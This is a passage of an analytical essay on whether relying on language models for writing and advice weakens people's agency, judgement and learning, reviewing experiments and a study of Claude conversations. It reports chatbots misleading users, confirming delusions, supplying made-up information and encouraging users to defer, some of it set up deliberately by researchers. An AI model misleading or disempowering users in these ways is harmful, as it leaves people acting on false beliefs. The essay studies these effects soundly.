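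The first premise is therefore a matter of degree, and it is more true of a eulogy than of most writing. It is true of the evenings that Nora spends writing alone. It is also largely true when she writes an outline for the model, since she has to decide that the silence belongs in the story and that the phone call ended it. When she gives the model only a one-line prompt, she never gets past the hunch, so she may have failed to form a thought about her father rather than handed one over.

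### What a prompt leaves open

O'Sullivan describes a generated text as one of thousands of possible articulations, chosen by processes unrelated to the user's judgement. How far that is true depends on the prompt. Nora's one-line prompt gives her father's name, age and hobby, but not what he was like, how he treated people, or whether the eulogy should mention the silence. The model might write "He taught us that anything broken can be mended with patience", which suits a man who repaired radios but would also suit thousands of other fathers.

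The outline leaves much less for the model to decide, though perhaps more than Nora expects. She asked for the two years of silence, but the model still has to choose how to describe it. Calling it "a stubbornness they shared" divides the blame in a way that "a hurt he never explained" does not. So the claim that the model settles *most* of what writing would have settled holds for the one-line prompt but looks doubtful for the outline.

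Users can also reject and edit a model's output, and *Cyborgism* (Kees and Janus, 2023) describes an unusually thorough way of doing this. It was written for researchers who wanted language models to help with AI safety but didn't want to build autonomous agents, and it favours base models, which have not gone through post-training. Its main example is Loom, a program that displays a text as a tree. The user asks for several continuations from any point, follows one, prunes the rest, and goes back to branch again when the text drifts. Kees and Janus contrast a "genie", a system that carries out orders and to which the user outsources all agency, with a "cyborg", in which human preferences coordinate the whole process and "the human is the only one steering".

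Someone who picks one of four continuations at each of ten points has real control, because they are selecting from 4¹⁰ possible texts, a little over a million. But the model proposed every sentence in those texts, except any the user typed.

The forum user metasemi, who liked the proposal, objected that "'The human is doing the steering', stated unconditionally, is false." Steering also happens within each stretch of text that the model writes. Human values learned in training influence that text, and the characters that a model plays sometimes appear to pursue goals. Kees and Janus partly concede the point. They see a significant risk of building systems in which the human is not the source of agency, because nobody has made their intuitions about agency precise. They also complain that post-training filters a model's output through preferences and biases of its own. So by their own account,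 the claim that the human does the steering does not apply to the kind of chatbot that Nora would use.

Rejecting and editing suggestions in everyday writing seems to give people weaker control than Loom does. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short statement on whether social media is good for society. While they wrote, an assistant based on the older model GPT-3 suggested a continuation whenever they paused for about two seconds, and the researchers had instructed it to argue for one side. The researchers replayed each session to the writer and asked what they had been thinking. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from a similar experiment, 462 of them without AI.

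Writers with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but saved only about 7.5% of their time because they spent so long reading suggestions. Their essays favoured the topics the assistant raised, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted from it. Some participants who disliked a suggestion argued against it, so the assistant still determined their subject. Edits often kept the assistant's framing. For example, one participant cut "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" but kept the rest of the claim.

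The assistant was one-sided by design, which probably made the shift in topics larger than it would be with an ordinary writing tool. A talkative friend sitting beside the writer might have a similar effect. Still, Bhat and colleagues identify a limit to the control writers get from being able to reject suggestions, because their participants could choose whether to accept an idea but not which ideas they saw.

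### Directors, senior authors and later endorsement

People can have a lot of agency over a work without making every choice in it. Film directors mostly don't act, architects rarely lay bricks, and the editor of an anthology may write none of it. The third premise allows for such cases by counting choices that people control as well as choices that they make, but it sets no threshold for how much control is enough.

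Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Without Writing*, answer this for research papers with a pair of cases. Professor Smith gives her postdoc a thesis, a rough structure and some representative citations. The postdoc writes a draft, Smith criticises it, the postdoc revises it, and Smith checks the argument and the references before she signs as senior author. Professor Jones does exactly the same with a language model. Smith meets the widely used authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors because she contributed substantially to the conception, reviewed the draft critically, approved the final version and accepted accountability for it. Jones did all of this too, so if Smith is an author, Jones is one as well. They argue that anyone who rejects this conclusion should revise the criteria, and that many human researchers would then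 lose their authorship.

The analogy is more persuasive about authorship than about agency. Smith gets credit under the criteria even though she handed some choices to Charlie. Charlie may be the only person who knows why the paper takes up one objection before another, and in Jones's case perhaps nobody knows. Hurshman and colleagues accept that Jones has to check more than Smith does, and that her contribution is probably less authorial than that of someone who wrote the whole paper alone. They also say that their argument may not apply to literary prose, where articulating ideas and images is among the author's most important work. A eulogy is closer to literary prose than to a medical paper. Nora with her outline more or less meets all four criteria, but that doesn't show that the words about her father express her own thinking.

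They suggest that Jones makes the text her own by assenting to it as an expression of what she wants to say. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended a general version of this view, which Schiller and colleagues apply to AI assistants. He compared two addicts who act on the same craving. One endorses the craving and the other wishes he were free of it, and only the first fully owns what he does. In Frankfurt's view, it doesn't matter where the desire came from. By this standard, Nora can own the sentence about mending broken things with patience, as long as she reads it and stands behind it.

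People often use others' words at funerals. A mourner who reads a psalm has chosen it, usually over others, and it may express what she feels better than anything she could have written, but nobody thinks she composed it. Similarly, Nora's endorsement of the sentence seems to be enough to make her answerable for it, but it doesn't show that she formed the judgement it expresses.

It also matters how easily Nora would have endorsed something else. Suppose the model had written "He had no patience with people and endless patience with radios". If she would have approved that just as readily, her approval of the first sentence is very weak evidence of what she thinks of her father. A film director who keeps an actor's unexpected reading of a line is in a better position, because she has usually seen other takes and has some idea of what the scene needs. Endorsement counts for more when the person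 could have refused and had grounds for refusing. Nora has grounds in the outline version, because she can compare the draft with what she asked for. With the one-line prompt, she could check the draft against her memories of her father, but she would have to consult them, which writing the prompt didn't require.

How much a text feels like one's own is a poor guide to how much agency the writer has handed over. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) cites research in which writing with AI reduced people's sense of ownership and having to write longer prompts restored part of it. That fits the difference between Nora's outline and her single line. But *Authorship Drift* (2026) notes that people's claims of authorship differ from their measured contributions. *AnchoredAI* (2025) describes a study whose participants credited human ghostwriters more willingly than AI, although they hadn't done the writing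 themselves in either case.

### Less agency over one text, or less agency

Whether using a model reduces someone's agency depends on what they would have done without it. If Nora would otherwise have written the eulogy herself, she loses some agency by using the one-line prompt. If she would have been too upset to speak, and the vicar would have said a few words from a template, she loses little with the prompt and gains a good deal with the outline. Fourie's slow writer of English may even have more control with the model than without it, because she no longer has to settle for the sentences she can manage on her own.

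Delegation can also let people consider more options, as the manager's ten drafts did. Fourie works out how many more by treating an argument as a search among candidate versions. With a budget of B hours, a cost of c_v to produce each version and c_s to check it, a writer can examine

n = B / (c_v + c_s)

of them. If she has forty hours, and each version takes seven hours to write and one to check, she can examine five. If a model cuts the writing to one hour, she can examine twenty. She still has to do all the checking herself.

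Masley's *The lump of cognition fallacy* argues more generally that delegating thought to chatbots doesn't leave people with less to think about, because thinking usually creates more to think about. He compares the opposite view to the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. Someone who watches a film has outsourced the story, music and lighting, but may come out with more thoughts than if they had imagined a story of their own. Masley has chatbots find sources, as a human research assistant might, and then reads and checks the sources himself.

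Downes (2025) makes a related objection to the claim that people are outsourcing the formation of their thoughts to AI. He points out that the same would be true of the mass media, reading or a maths class. This is fair, but readers can usually distinguish a book author's thoughts from their own. Users can lose that distinction more easily when a generated text is written in the first person under their own name.

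Masley defends delegating some thinking, but he thinks it is bad to outsource thinking that builds tacit knowledge a person will need later, expresses care for someone, or is a valuable experience in itself. He also thinks it is bad when faking the thinking would be deceptive, or when the stakes are very high and the person doesn't fully trust the helper. He gives homework and messages on dating apps as examples. *Outsourcing thinking*, a blog post written in reply in January 2026, accepts almost all of this list but disagrees with Masley about how much of life it covers.

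Masley says that faking a dating message is deceptive because the recipient wants to know what the sender is really like. His critic extends this to personal communication in general, and to any text in which a named person addresses an audience, though not to recipes, documentation or computer code. The critic applies this even when the meaning came from the person and the model only improved the wording, because "the words are the meaning". The critic also takes a broad view of tacit knowledge, arguing that a researcher who hands all the dull administration of a project to a chatbot may gain time for research but will lose some sense of owning the project and some of the knowledge needed for larger decisions about it. The critic agrees with Masley that the amount of thinking isn't fixed, but denies that one thought is as good for a person as another.

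The reply is right that the total amount of thinking was never the main issue. If Nora spends the two evenings on her tax return, she has done as much thinking, but none of it was about her father. But if we accept the claim that changing the words always changes the meaning, we would have to object to a friend tidying up her grammar. The critic concedes that careful users might avoid the harm, but thinks getting help with grammar is too close to having the model write for most people to keep the two separate.

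Both writers would presumably object to the one-line eulogy, which fails at least the tests of care and deception. They would probably disagree about the outline. Masley's reasons don't rule it out, since Nora did the remembering and choosing, but his critic would ask whose words the mourners were hearing. They might disagree completely about the grant letter, because Masley could treat it as routine office work, while his critic would see a person writing to people who were about to be disappointed.

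### Taking a choice back

A user who skims and signs has handed off choices, but that alone does not sequester them. Nora can read her eulogy and delete any line. In that sense, a generated text is far more open than the fund with secret holdings. But to take back a choice, she has to notice that there was one and have some reason to choose differently.

Omissions are the hardest thing to notice. The eulogy from the one-line prompt doesn't mention the two years of silence because Nora never told the model about them. She could read the draft ten times without noticing they were missing, unless she thought of them herself.

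The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed were confident that they could take things back. One said exactly that, but acknowledged that the text had moved away from their initial neutral position and that this no longer bothered them. Being able to undo whatever they disagree with gives people little protection if the text has changed their minds. Two participants had also begun to accept suggestions without reading them to the end.

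Fourie proposes two mechanisms that would make choices hard to recover even for someone who is trying. In one, the first generated draft becomes the standard by which the writer judges every alternative. The quality that she perceives in a version is its true quality, plus a bonus for resembling that draft, plus random error:

perceived quality = true quality + α × similarity to the first draft + error

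Suppose Nora's own opening deserves 7 out of 10 and one in the model's style deserves 6. If α is 2 and their similarities to the draft are 0.1 and 0.9, then, ignoring the error, she rates them 7.2 and 7.8 and keeps the worse one. Asking for more versions won't help, because the same bonus for similarity distorts every comparison. Fourie expects α to be larger when the writer is unsure of herself.

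The other mechanism is impatience. People used to have to make an attempt because the page would otherwise stay blank, but now a model can give them a plausible draft without one. A patient writer tries again whenever the expected improvement exceeds the effort. Someone who discounts later benefits by a factor β tries again only if β times the expected improvement exceeds the effort, so if β is 0.5, the improvement must be more than twice the effort. Fourie says that nobody has tested either mechanism on scholars. Experiments are needed to find out how often people let a model's choices stand.

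O'Sullivan's own reason for thinking the choices are lost is less convincing. He says that users can't know whether a generated text is the one they would have arrived at, because they skipped the process by which they would have found out. That is true, but Nora writing alone on Tuesday can't know what she would have written on Wednesday either. It is enough that she can still make a choice, even if she can't recover the one she would have made.

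As a precaution, Fourie recommends that authors write down the question, the main claim, the evidence, the causal story and whatever remains uncertain before asking for finished prose. These notes can be rough, since they are only there to compare the draft with. He offers this as a practice to test, not a settled rule. Nora can use her outline in the same way. If the draft describes the silence as "a stubbornness they shared", she can check her outline, see that she never said so, and decide whether it is true.

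*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It says that delegation can help people while they retain "evaluative control", and that the risks begin when they stop doing the reasoning needed to assess the results.

Schiller and colleagues describe a case in which no such notes would exist. They expect AI assistants to get better at predicting what people want and acting on it, and so to "intercept" initiatives that people would otherwise have taken. An assistant that can read someone's email, calendar and location can notify them when to leave for a meeting before they have looked up where it is. This saves trouble, but it also removes an occasion for deciding whether to go. The three philosophers think this could develop in two ways. An assistant might hold people to their existing preferences, making it harder for them to notice that they now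 want something different. Or it might learn how changeable they are and keep adjusting to hold their attention.

They present this as a philosophical framework, with no data on how often it happens, and a long-serving human assistant also anticipates an employer's wishes. But their case is enough to support the fifth step. Suppose Nora's phone finds the undertaker's message and puts a finished eulogy among her drafts before she has sat down to think. She can still delete it, but she would first have to realise that she had not yet decided what she wanted to say.

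Of the three original versions, only the one-line prompt comes close to sequestering anything, and even that depends on what Nora does next. If her brother tells her after the service that their father never taught anyone to mend anything, she can think about it and agree. She had the same memories the night before, so she could have noticed the mistake while there was still time to change the speech.

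## Evidence on whether users give up their own judgement

The sentence Nora read out was false, she didn't notice, and she could have corrected it from memory. Evidence that people hand their judgement to a model needs all three features. People who follow a model's correct answers may be making good use of help, and people who follow wrong answers they had no way to check have been misinformed.

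To find such cases, researchers have to know when the model is wrong. The simplest way is to make it wrong on purpose.

### Planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, looked for "cognitive surrender" in three experiments with 1,372 participants, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They use the term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces both intuition and deliberation. They contrast this with what psychologists call cognitive offloading, in which a person uses an outside aid to reduce mental work but continues to reason.

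Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. A chat window running GPT-4o appeared next to each puzzle, and participants could consult it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way.

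In the first experiment, participants who opened the chat and got a wrong answer accepted it 79.8% of the time. They opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it was set to give a wrong answer, so they adopted the wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles.

Even that overstates the chatbot's influence, because the planted answer was the one people tend to think of anyway. Someone who typed "ten cents" after the chatbot suggested it may already have had that answer in mind. Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot is a better measure of its influence. The 121 people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The 238 people with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. So the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points, which means they lost nearly a third of the correct answers they would probably have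 reached by themselves.

Participants didn't seem to notice the chatbot's mistakes. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, and those who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

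Across the three experiments, Shaw and Nave classify each case in which a participant opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong. They count it as surrender if the participant followed the wrong answer (73.2% of cases) and as offloading if the participant rejected it and answered correctly (19.7%). In the other 7.1%, the participant rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. This classification depends only on the final answer, so a participant who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like one who copied the answer without reading the explanation. The experiments therefore give good evidence that people adopted errors they could have caught, but weaker evidence that they had stopped thinking.

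### Money and feedback

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw in the chat, while the control group rejected 20.0%. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones. But they still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

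Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show which one helped. Two later studies from 2026, which used different tasks, examined the two separately.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied feedback. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, many of them about physics or probability, and then discussed five of these with an AI advisor. The researchers told the advisor to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right for some students and always wrong for others. The researchers used the final conversation to see what the students had learned from this.

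The hardest test was the final question of the third experiment, which had 420 students. It was the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. An advisor that had always been wrong before changed the minds of 21% of the students who had learned the correct answer after every conversation, and 48% of those who hadn't. Among the students who got no feedback, an advisor that had always been right changed the minds of 38%, a difference that could easily be chance, so four wrong answers in a row did not make the advisor less persuasive to them.

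Feedback also made students easier to mislead. After they had seen the advisor be right four times, it persuaded 67% of them to abandon a correct answer on the fifth. They had learned to trust it from its good record, as people do with human experts.

Some other students in the experiment received only a message stating the advisor's answer. Of these, 17% changed their minds, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The instructions described the messages as coming from an "experimental" assistant, which may have made them less convincing. Still, if people were just deferring to the machine's authority, the answer alone should have worked nearly as well as an argument. Much of what looks like giving up judgement may be ordinary persuasion, in which people think about the question but follow the model's line of reasoning.

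In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied financial incentives without feedback, and whether people choose to answer at all or decide they don't know enough. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got these details wrong almost every time.

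In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6%. In a replication with wrong answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. Another experiment measured confidence, which rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 when AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

The researchers then paid participants ten cents for a correct answer, deducted ten cents for a wrong one, and changed nothing if they declined to answer. Participants would therefore gain money on average only by answering when they had a better than even chance of being right. Reminding them of this before every question made them consult the model less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. But they still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% among people who faced the same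 terms without AI. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results.

Much the same happened to the foundation manager, whose draft gave her a reason before she noticed that she lacked one.

### When deference is reasonable

People often defer to doctors, reference books and colleagues, and would know very little if they didn't. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since it may be sensible to rely on a system that is usually right.

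The chatbot in the first experiment was right about half the time, while people without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Someone who copied every answer without reading the question could therefore have expected to do slightly better than the average person working alone. People who had the chatbot averaged about 51% over all their puzzles, because its right answers helped them more than its wrong answers hurt them. Copying stopped being attractive when money and feedback gave people a reason to try, as participants then solved 63.3% of the puzzles with the chatbot and 64.2% without it.

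The students' deference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also looks less foolish given how tricky the questions were. Students in the first two experiments got 49% of them right, no better than chance. Somebody with that record on physics puzzles has good reason to listen to an advisor who can explain the physics. But the students could not tell from the explanations whether the advisor was worth listening to. A student whom the advisor had already talked out of a correct answer may even have counted that as another time the advisor was right.

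Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their experiment rules out sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice participants followed was nearly always wrong. But participants may not have known that, and whether it was unreasonable to follow the advice depends on what they had reason to believe about it. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5 and two other recent models, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right about the others. Someone used to those models had some reason to expect a correct answer about a football kit.

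Deference is justified when a person has good reason to think the source is more likely than they are to be right about the question, and would stop deferring if that reason no longer held. The experiments suggest that people often meet the first condition but do much worse on the second unless somebody tells them promptly when the advice was wrong. Few people who ask a chatbot about a career move or a quarrel will get that feedback.

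The words "about the question at hand" also matter, because a model that is right 99% of the time about physics still has no information about a budget it was never given, or about how patient Nora's father was. So a model's good general record would justify the manager in accepting its grammar, and perhaps its tone, but not its reason for refusing the grant. More deference will be justified as models become more accurate, but they will still lack facts that nobody has given them.

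### Delegation in real conversations

Puzzles and film trivia matter very little to the people who answer them, and ten or twenty cents gives them little reason to think hard. People might be more careful with decisions about their own lives, so it helps to look at what they actually ask language models.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly examining its own product. The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

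Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort this person's beliefs by leading them to think the forest is only scrubland. It might distort their value judgement by pressing them to rank economic needs above nature when they don't see things that way. Or they might know the facts and their own mind but, being short of time, send in a comment drafted by the chatbot that doesn't express their position. This would distort their action, as in the case of the grant letter.

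Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. A smaller Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". For actions, asking "should I send this now?" is mild because the user keeps the authority to decide. Handing over significant decisions in isolated cases is moderate, and handing over many decisions in several areas of life is severe. For beliefs, a case is severe if the chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information. For values, it is severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgement to the chatbot.

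Anthropic gives approximate rates for each grade in its own summary of the research:

| Potential for distorted… | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were most common where people had most at stake, so high stakes don't stop everyone from handing decisions over. These cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software.

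The rates for severe cases are less certain than they look. When the researchers compared the larger model's grades with human ones, more than 95% were within one level of each other, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Moderate cases of delegated action are also about fifty times as common as severe ones. If the model mistakenly graded 2% of the moderate cases as severe, those errors alone would account for roughly the whole severe rate. The researchers say their figures are a broad picture, not precise estimates.

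The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In about 1 in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers' summary of these cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me". The study doesn't compare these cases with ones where people regretted messages they had written themselves.

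These counts are probably too low, because the researchers could detect regret only if the user came back to the same conversation and expressed it. Nora would not be counted, because her brother corrected her after the funeral and she had no reason to tell the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on the chatbot's words or moral verdicts against their own values. But it stayed above average when people had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, presumably because they still held the beliefs. This matches the confident wrong answers in the experiments. Approval ratings are therefore a poor warning signal,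 and developers who train models on them may be rewarding disempowering behaviour.

Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations. The researchers don't know why. More people may have begun to confide in the chatbot, or different people may have begun to leave ratings.

Users mostly asked for what they got, with messages like "what should I do?" and "write this for me", and seldom objected to the answer. Anthropic concludes that people were "voluntarily ceding" their agency and that Claude went along with it. This conclusion is convenient for the company, although Anthropic also says in its summary that Claude could have redirected users. Choosing to delegate is still an exercise of agency. Someone who always asks a well-organised friend to plan the holiday has chosen to, and can choose differently next year. This is harder to say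 of the users who told Claude that they couldn't think for themselves.

Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as disempowering in itself, so their study measures something different from the handing off of agency. If the manager's letter had happened to state the foundation's real reason, she would still have handed off the choice of reason, but she wouldn't have been disempowered. Someone who reaches a false belief through their own careful reasoning would also be disempowered under their definition, despite having handed nothing over.

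### Replacement, enhancement and displacement

They also do not count every lost skill as a loss of power. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars can still see the world accurately and act on their values. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) puts more emphasis on the effect on skill. It sorts the ways a device can take on mental work into three kinds. *Replacement* is neutral and typically leaves the person's abilities as they were. *Enhancement* is beneficial and typically teaches a new skill. *Displacement* is harmful and typically makes people lose a skill, while hiding the human labour behind the result.

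An alarm clock replaces the "knocker-upper", a person who woke workers. An abacus enhances mental arithmetic, because it needs a skilled user and practising on it improves the skill. A calculator replaces arithmetic for an adult who has already learned it, though Guest also calls this "likely enhancement" in one passage, so the boundary is not sharp. For a child who hasn't learned to add, using a calculator is displacement, because it lets the child avoid learning.

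By these standards, Guest classes using language models to write essays as displacement, because the prompt contributes little, the process is opaque, and the writer loses practice. This describes Nora's one-line prompt well. But the calculator example shows that the label depends on who is using the device and what they can already do, and Guest does not allow for this when classifying essay writing. Fourie's slow writer of English, for example, is more like the adult with a calculator than the child with one.

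The puzzle experiments can't settle which label fits, because they measured answers and not lasting ability. Shaw and Nave describe their results as a snapshot and call for studies of repeated use. In their second and third experiments, every participant got one puzzle, at a random point, without the chatbot. Those with no time limit or bonus solved it 46.9% of the time in the second experiment and 42.4% in the third, close to the 45.8% for people in the first experiment who never had a chatbot. The comparison is rough because the groups were recruited differently, but it is a small sign that people who had been copying answers a few minutes earlier could still think without the chatbot.

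## Evidence on whether reliance on models weakens learning

People who solve one puzzle without help, minutes after copying the answers to others, have had only a very short test of whether they can still think for themselves. The worry about learning concerns months and years, and it covers three losses. A pupil who has a model do her fractions may never learn to do them herself. An experienced doctor may get worse at spotting disease once software does part of the looking. Someone who delegates enough mental work of every kind might lose general abilities, such as attention and reasoning, that they need even for tasks they have never delegated.

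Cash and colleagues, who are psychologists, distinguish skills from the basic cognitive abilities that underlie every skill. Skills are learned behaviours, such as doing arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, while basic abilities include working memory and selective attention. They warn mainly that delegating to AI could weaken skills, because skills depend on practice. They are much less sure that basic abilities will suffer.

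### Failing to gain a skill

The best evidence concerns people learning something new, because researchers can give a model to some learners and not to others. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic such as combinatorics, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

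The researchers varied only the practice period and assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. Some classes had their textbooks and notes. Others had "GPT Base", a chat window running GPT-4 with instructions to act as a tutor. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with longer hidden instructions. These included the correct solution to each problem, the teachers' list of common student mistakes, and a direction to give hints without revealing the answer.

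Pupils with textbooks averaged 28 out of 100 in practice. GPT Base raised that score by about 14 points (48%), and GPT Tutor by about 36 points (127%). In the exam, pupils who had practised with textbooks averaged 32. Those who had used GPT Base scored about five points (17%) lower, while those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the textbook group. The GPT Base pupils didn't think they had learned less than the others, and the GPT Tutor pupils thought they had done better than they had.

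Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Base harmed pupils mainly because they used it as a "crutch" and never worked through the material, rather than because it taught them mistakes. When the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly only 51% of the time, and its errors lowered practice scores. But its logical errors, which were much more common than its arithmetic errors, made no clear difference to pupils' scores on the matching exam problems. If the conclusion is right, a more accurate model would not remove the problem.

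In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among working programmers. They ran the study at Anthropic, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the assistant. They recruited 52 people who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and could read instructions and search the web. Half also had the assistant, which could write the whole solution if asked.

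The programmers who had used the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower than those who hadn't on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI. They also hadn't saved a significant amount of time, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without the assistant had run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had it, and fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio works. Someone who relies on a model to write code needs to be able to find its mistakes, and the assistant's users had learned this skill least well.

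Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by what they had done with it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
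| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The top and bottom halves of the table differ strikingly, but the groups are tiny and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understands the general ideas behind Trio may ask better questions and would have done better in the quiz anyway. Still, programmers who typed out the assistant's code by hand did about as well in the quiz as those who pasted it in, so spending more time on the code didn't help unless they were also thinking about it.

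People who only want information can also learn less when they use an AI. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment by Melumad and Yun in which participants read up on a topic using either Google or an AI, then wrote advice for a friend without any help. Those who had used the AI spent less time learning and learned less. Their advice was shorter and more similar from person to person, and readers found it less helpful. The Google users had to open several pages and put the information together themselves, which is probably why they learned more.

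### Giving up sooner

A learner who has missed some practice can catch up if she is willing to keep trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether help from a model reduces that willingness. In the first of three online experiments, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had a sidebar with GPT-5, which already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the right answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone got the same three further problems.

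Participants who had been given the assistant solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. This comparison has a serious flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the assistant. Together with a failed attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 participants without the assistant but only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without it had probably lost many of its weakest members.

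In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with three easy problems before anyone had help. People who had had the assistant later solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for the others. This gap of 6 percentage points was smaller than the 17 points in the first experiment but still statistically significant. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was not significant. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. People who had had the assistant answered 76% correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for the others. The researchers counted an answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the text that quickly.

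Adults are unlikely to lose reading ability in ten minutes, so the third result probably reflects reduced effort. But the extra skipping would explain only about half of the difference in each experiment, even if participants would have solved every extra problem they skipped. Careless answers may explain some of the rest, and missed practice may also have contributed on the fraction problems.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After seeing a program solve problems in seconds, they may feel that working without it takes unreasonably long. They also miss the chance to learn what they can do by themselves. A less worrying possibility is that people were annoyed at losing a convenient tool in the middle of a dull task that paid the same whether or not they tried. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so they can't tell whether the effect would last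 until the next day.

Participants in the second experiment also reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the fraction problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the 77% for the group that never had the assistant. People who reported ignoring the assistant solved 89%. The assistant can hardly have improved the scores of people who didn't use it, so the people who chose different ways of using it must have differed in other ways too, even though their scores on the easy problems had been similar. Those differences could also explain why people who asked for answers scored lower.

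All these experiments were short, so longer records can help show whether the losses last. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the problems that AI could easily do for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. This fits the experiments' results, although other things also changed in education during those ten years.

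*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, skill grew more slowly when practice records showed a stronger pattern associated with AI use, but this was not the case among users linked to two selective programming competitions. The study suggests that these competitions select people who use AI alongside practice rather than instead of it. Two programmers could therefore submit equally good code but learn very different amounts from writing it.

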